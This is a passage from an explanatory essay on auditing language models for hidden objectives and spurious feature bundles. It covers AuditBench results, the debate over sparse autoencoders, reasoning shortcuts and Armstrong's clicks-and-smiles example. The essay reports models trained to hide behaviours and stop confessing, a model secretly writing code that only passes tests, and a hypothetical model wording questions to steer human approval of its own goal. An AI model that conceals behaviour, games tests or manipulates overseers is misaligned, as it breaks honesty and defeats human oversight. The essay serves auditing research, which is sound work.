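Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

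| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, written by another AI | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words another AI had written | 51.6% |
| Conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

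Success also depended on how the model had been trained. The agent did best with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, succeeding in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged over the tools. The average fell to 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. For these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even the higher figures overstate the agent's success, because an auditor with ten guesses doesn't know which one is right.

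Discovering a behaviour is also easier than locating the representation behind it. The most successful tools worked entirely through the model's inputs and outputs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search inside two language models. The researchers had made small additions to the models that caused them to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend an ancient theory of planetary motion or advocate a parody religion. Using sparse autoencoders, they found latents that activated most strongly on passages naming these objectives. Suppressing the latents reduced the share of answers expressing the objectives from 100 per cent to zero.

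This is good evidence that the latents influenced the behaviour. But the researchers found them by comparing transcripts where the objective appeared with ones where it did not, and an auditor who has such transcripts already knows much of what the objective is.

Other methods need a copy of the model from before it acquired the objective. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that the old and new models give each possible next word. On Spanish text, the new model in the game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave colour words higher probabilities than the old one did, which matched its belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing them. On school mathematics problems, the comparison revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English prose might have missed both. If a goal developed gradually throughout training, there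 may also be no earlier copy to compare.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. A natural goal may also have no single location in the model. In the CoinRun agents, for example, two parts had learned different things.

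### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that the auditor hasn't named, so their reliability matters both for locating a goal and for listing its parts. Researchers published several discouraging results in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. Adding the autoencoder probes to a researcher's methods gave no consistent improvement, even when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

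Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of requests. A probe using a single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 latents fitted them but did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar requests. As a result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

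*Position* (2025) replies that these tests use autoencoders to act on concepts that researchers already know, while autoencoders' strength is finding unknown ones. An audit needs the unknown ones, and the critics' own work offers some support for the claim that autoencoders can find them. Smith and colleagues used autoencoders to discover that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

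Simpler methods could find such correlations too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when they found a strong alternative. They still see practical advantages in autoencoders, since many latents already have descriptions and a classifier can be broken down into several features instead of one.

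*AuditBench* tests more directly whether autoencoders help with auditing. On average, they helped the agent little. In one case, they raised the number of runs in which the agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. In another, the model was secretly writing code that only passed the tests, and the autoencoders revealed features about the format of programming contests. The agent did not connect these features to the model's behavior and asked general questions about puzzles.

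In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend autoencoders for another use, changing what a model writes. They used labelled posts from internet forums to select latents, and the latents worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as a prompt. Because the method starts from labels, it doesn't resolve doubts about whether autoencoders can find unknown features. The evidence so far supports using autoencoders to suggest what an auditor should test, but not to certify that there is nothing else to find.

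### Listing the features

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied auditors who don't know which spurious correlation to look for. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and others not to. They then tested methods that highlight important pixels, measure a concept's influence or find the most influential training images. The methods often detected the tag and stripes if the researchers knew to look for them, but had trouble detecting the blur even then.

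For the case where the spurious feature was unknown, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of ordinary pictures that didn't contain it. For hand X-rays, they compared the explanations for classifiers that relied on the tag with those for classifiers that didn't. Three of the four highlighting methods gave similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical explanations. They conclude that these methods would not reveal the problem. That may be too strong, since they describe scores in this range as weak similarity, and someone who had both classifiers might have noticed a difference. But an auditor usually has only one classifier. The highlighting methods also often marked the tag when the classifier didn't rely on it.

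Their study of 200 people gives clearer evidence. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious feature.

| Explanation | Participants not warned about spurious features | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
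| Influence of concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw the influence of concepts rejected the classifier. Seeing influential training images also lowered unwarned participants' rating of a sound classifier to 3, so this type of explanation seems to have made them doubtful in general.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and argued that some of these methods may be effective. *UNMASK* has since automated more of the search. It generates possible surface features of a text as short executable rules, keeps those that pass statistical tests, and then makes small edits to texts to check whether a classifier uses them. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, but a program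 must be able to recognise them. This approach suits punctuation and particular words much better than lying, which was already among the weakest features in the contests between text features.

Even a complete list would create a large number of combinations. For $n$ features, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A set of 37 features has 666 possible pairs, and a set of 10,000 has 49,995,000. Testing every pair in the larger set, with 100 examples in each of the pair's two crossed cells, would take about 10 billion examples. Bundles can also have more than two parts, and 10,000 features form about 167 billion groups of three.

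An auditor wouldn't have to test every pair, because counting how often features occur together in the training data would show which pairs rarely occur apart. If one pair in a thousand qualified, about 50,000 would remain. Even then, a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those pairs would give the auditor 500 false leads.

An item on the list can itself be a bundle. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, but did not respond to the French translation. The label left out the language, so someone who relied on it would have assumed that the latent detected the meaning in any language.

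Other features are missing because the model has not learned them yet. In Armstrong's example, the AI has a feature for clicks before it has one for smiles. An auditor who knows about smiles can still test for the bundle, but sometimes the auditor cannot describe the relevant distinction either. A physicist in 1800, for example, could not have included relativistic mass in a list of features to test. Auditors would therefore have to revise their lists and repeat the tests as models and people learn more.

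### Detecting a bundle before its features separate

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons throughout its training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, studies networks that first translate an input into concepts and then use those concepts to work out an answer. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a network answers correctly but its concepts don't mean what people intended. For example, a driving system might confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car has to stop for both. The confusion would matter in an ambulance that is allowed to pass a red light but must not hit a pedestrian.

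The system can confuse pedestrians with red lights simply because both require the same action, even if they don't appear together. An auditor who searched the training data for features that occur together could therefore miss this kind of merging.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, explain why the usual training cannot correct it. Suppose a network sees images of two digits and learns only their sum. If $S(y)$ is the set of digit pairs $c$ that add up to $y$, the probability that the network gives to the correct sum is

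$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in S(y)} P(c \mid x)$$

For images of a 3 and a 7, the label is 10. Nine pairs add up to 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). A network certain of (3, 7) and one certain of (8, 2) both give the correct sum a probability of 1. Moving probability from one of the nine pairs to another leaves the probability of 10 unchanged, so training on this example cannot favour the right pair.

The problem is worse when the network must also learn how to get from concepts to answers. Bortolotti and colleagues count the shortcuts for deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. There are 64 if people supply the rule for combining the digits, and about 100,000 if the network learns the rule too. In one shortcut, the network represents only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), then subtracts the second number from the first.

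| First digit | Second digit | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| even | odd (never in training) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The network is right in every case that appeared in training. To find the error, an auditor has to test the network on the combination missing from training or examine the concepts it learned.

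A little extra information can be enough. Galván-López and colleagues gave their network one labelled image of each digit, along with altered copies of it. The network scores each possible digit for a new image by the squared distance between the digit's representation and the image's, and favours pairs of digits that add up correctly and resemble the images. Suppose the first image has a squared distance of 1 from "3" and 4 from "8", and the second has a squared distance of 1 from "7" and 5 from "2". The total is 2 for the correct pair, (3, 7), and 9 for (8, 2), so the odds in favour of (3, 7) over (8, 2) are $e^{9-2}$, or about 1,100 to 1.

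The network recognised 96 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 27 per cent for a method without labelled examples. On small sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 32 to 99 per cent. An earlier method that also used one labelled example per concept did about as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from the examples.

An audit therefore needs labels for the component features as well as the final answer. The labelled examples must also separate those features, and a single photograph of a cow on grass does not separate the cow from the grass. Digits on a plain background avoid this problem, and everyone agrees on what a 3 is. It is much less obvious which single example would show what counts as a satisfied customer. Bortolotti and colleagues also found that common remedies, even when combined, often fail when the network has to learn the step from concepts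 to answers.

### Telling spurious bundles from sound ones

An auditor who finds a bundle still has to decide whether its features will stay together, which depends on why they occurred together. Some researchers look for signs of spurious features that don't require knowing why. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) assumes that examples affected by a spurious feature form separate groups in a network's representations. But mute swans and black swans might also form separate groups, and that separation wouldn't be a mistake. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) similarly warns that patterns in the network's own features can mix a spurious division with real differences in meaning and with noise. Its method therefore looks for suspected spurious features in several representations of the same examples and tests each one in the network under examination.

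*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a network's errors instead. Its method calculates how a small correction to each error would change the concepts inside the network. For example, if a network relies on grass to detect cows, strengthening its grass concept would help when it fails to detect a cow on sand, and weakening that concept would help when it detects a cow in an empty field. Spurious concepts tend to show this pattern more strongly than concepts that belong to the class. But if the auditor's data contain no crossed cases, the network may make no errors of this kind, leaving the method little to analyze.

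Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. A doctor, for example, knows that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with the age of a patient's bones. AI systems can supply some of this judgement, but the evidence for relying on them is modest. Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by their relevance to a task, and dropped the less relevant ones. This slightly improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in two of three tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight.

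A sound bundle in a model's goal can also become spurious when the model gains new abilities, as happened with clicks and smiles once the AI could rig the survey.

### Acting on a finding

An auditor who finds a spurious bundle can respond by making the model cautious. Armstrong suggests starting with a rule close to taking the minimum, which means scoring each action by the possible goal it serves worst. The table below uses his example of clicks and smiles with the invented scores from earlier, and adds a third possible goal, short conversations.

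| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Lower of the two | Short conversations | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give good service | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rig the survey | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Force people to smile | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With only clicks and smiles on the list, a cautious model gives good service, whereas maximising a weighted mixture of the two could still lead to rigging the survey. But if satisfied customers also had short conversations in training, and somebody adds brevity to the list, good service gets the lowest score and the cautious model chooses either of the harmful policies over it. Caution protects people only if the list includes what they care about and leaves out irrelevant goals that conflict with it.

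The model or its developers can also ask people about crossed cases. Armstrong recommends questions that best distinguish between goals that fit the training data but are hard to pursue together. Asking whether a customer who clicked "satisfied" after being tricked should count as satisfied would help separate clicks from satisfaction. One answer may settle many similar cases, though the experiments with text features suggest it won't always carry over to the opposite crossed case.

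Armstrong warns that a capable system could steer the answers it gets. Suppose a model requests permission to fill in the survey on its customers' behalf. It could phrase the request as "Should I save customers time by completing the survey for them?" or as "Should I record that customers are satisfied without asking them?" People might say yes to the first question and no to the second. If the model can predict this, it can choose its own goal and get people to approve it by choosing the wording.

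Developers could teach the model which questions are manipulative, but Armstrong points out that it might learn to influence those lessons too. Eventually, it could know in advance how to get any answer from people. He thinks people would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement to complete its goals. One reader of his essay suggested that the part of the system that chooses the questions should not share the goals of the part that makes other decisions. An independent auditor could also choose the questions, which would help as long as the model couldn't influence the auditor or the evidence the auditor sees.

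Retraining is the most direct response when the network still represents the features separately. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* assumes this separation, leaves the network's representations unchanged and corrects how the classifier uses them. *Let Samples Speak* removes the spurious feature from the representation before fine-tuning the classifier. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* suppresses the feature while the network is in use, without retraining. If the network has merged the features completely, developers have to retrain the representation itself with examples in which the features appear separately.

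They also have to check the result with new crossed cases, since a model may learn the answers to the old ones without learning the distinction. Asking the model whether it has changed is not a reliable check. In *AuditBench*, researchers trained models to stop confessing to their behaviour without changing it. The behaviour remained, and confessions became much rarer.

### What a limited audit could certify

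Under these conditions, an audit could support a narrow statement about a particular version of a model. For example, auditors might report that they tested 40 named pairs of features in customer-service conversations and found that the model's choices followed the intended feature in all but a stated share of crossed cases. If they also altered the model's internal activity and its choices changed as expected, they could say which representation was partly responsible. They would have to state who judged the features to be spurious and what the model could do during the test.

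The number of tests limits how strong a claim the auditor can make. If a model makes no errors in 300 independent crossed cases, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such cases is below about 1 per cent. This limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so it doesn't cover a model that searches for the rare cases where a customer clicks without being satisfied or is satisfied without clicking.

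A failure to find a hidden objective would be weaker evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of models have one, and an audit detects it 58 per cent of the time without ever raising a false alarm. The chance that a model has a hidden objective after the audit finds nothing is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

If an audit that detects 22.2 per cent of hidden objectives finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. The detection rates come from *AuditBench*, but the 10 per cent starting figure is invented, and the agent's ten guesses would produce many false alarms in a real audit.

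A limited audit could certify that developers had found and corrected particular bundles, and report how well the corrections worked in the cases tested, but it could not rule out other bundles in the model's goals. Developers would need to repeat the audit after further training and whenever they gave the model new tools or permissions.
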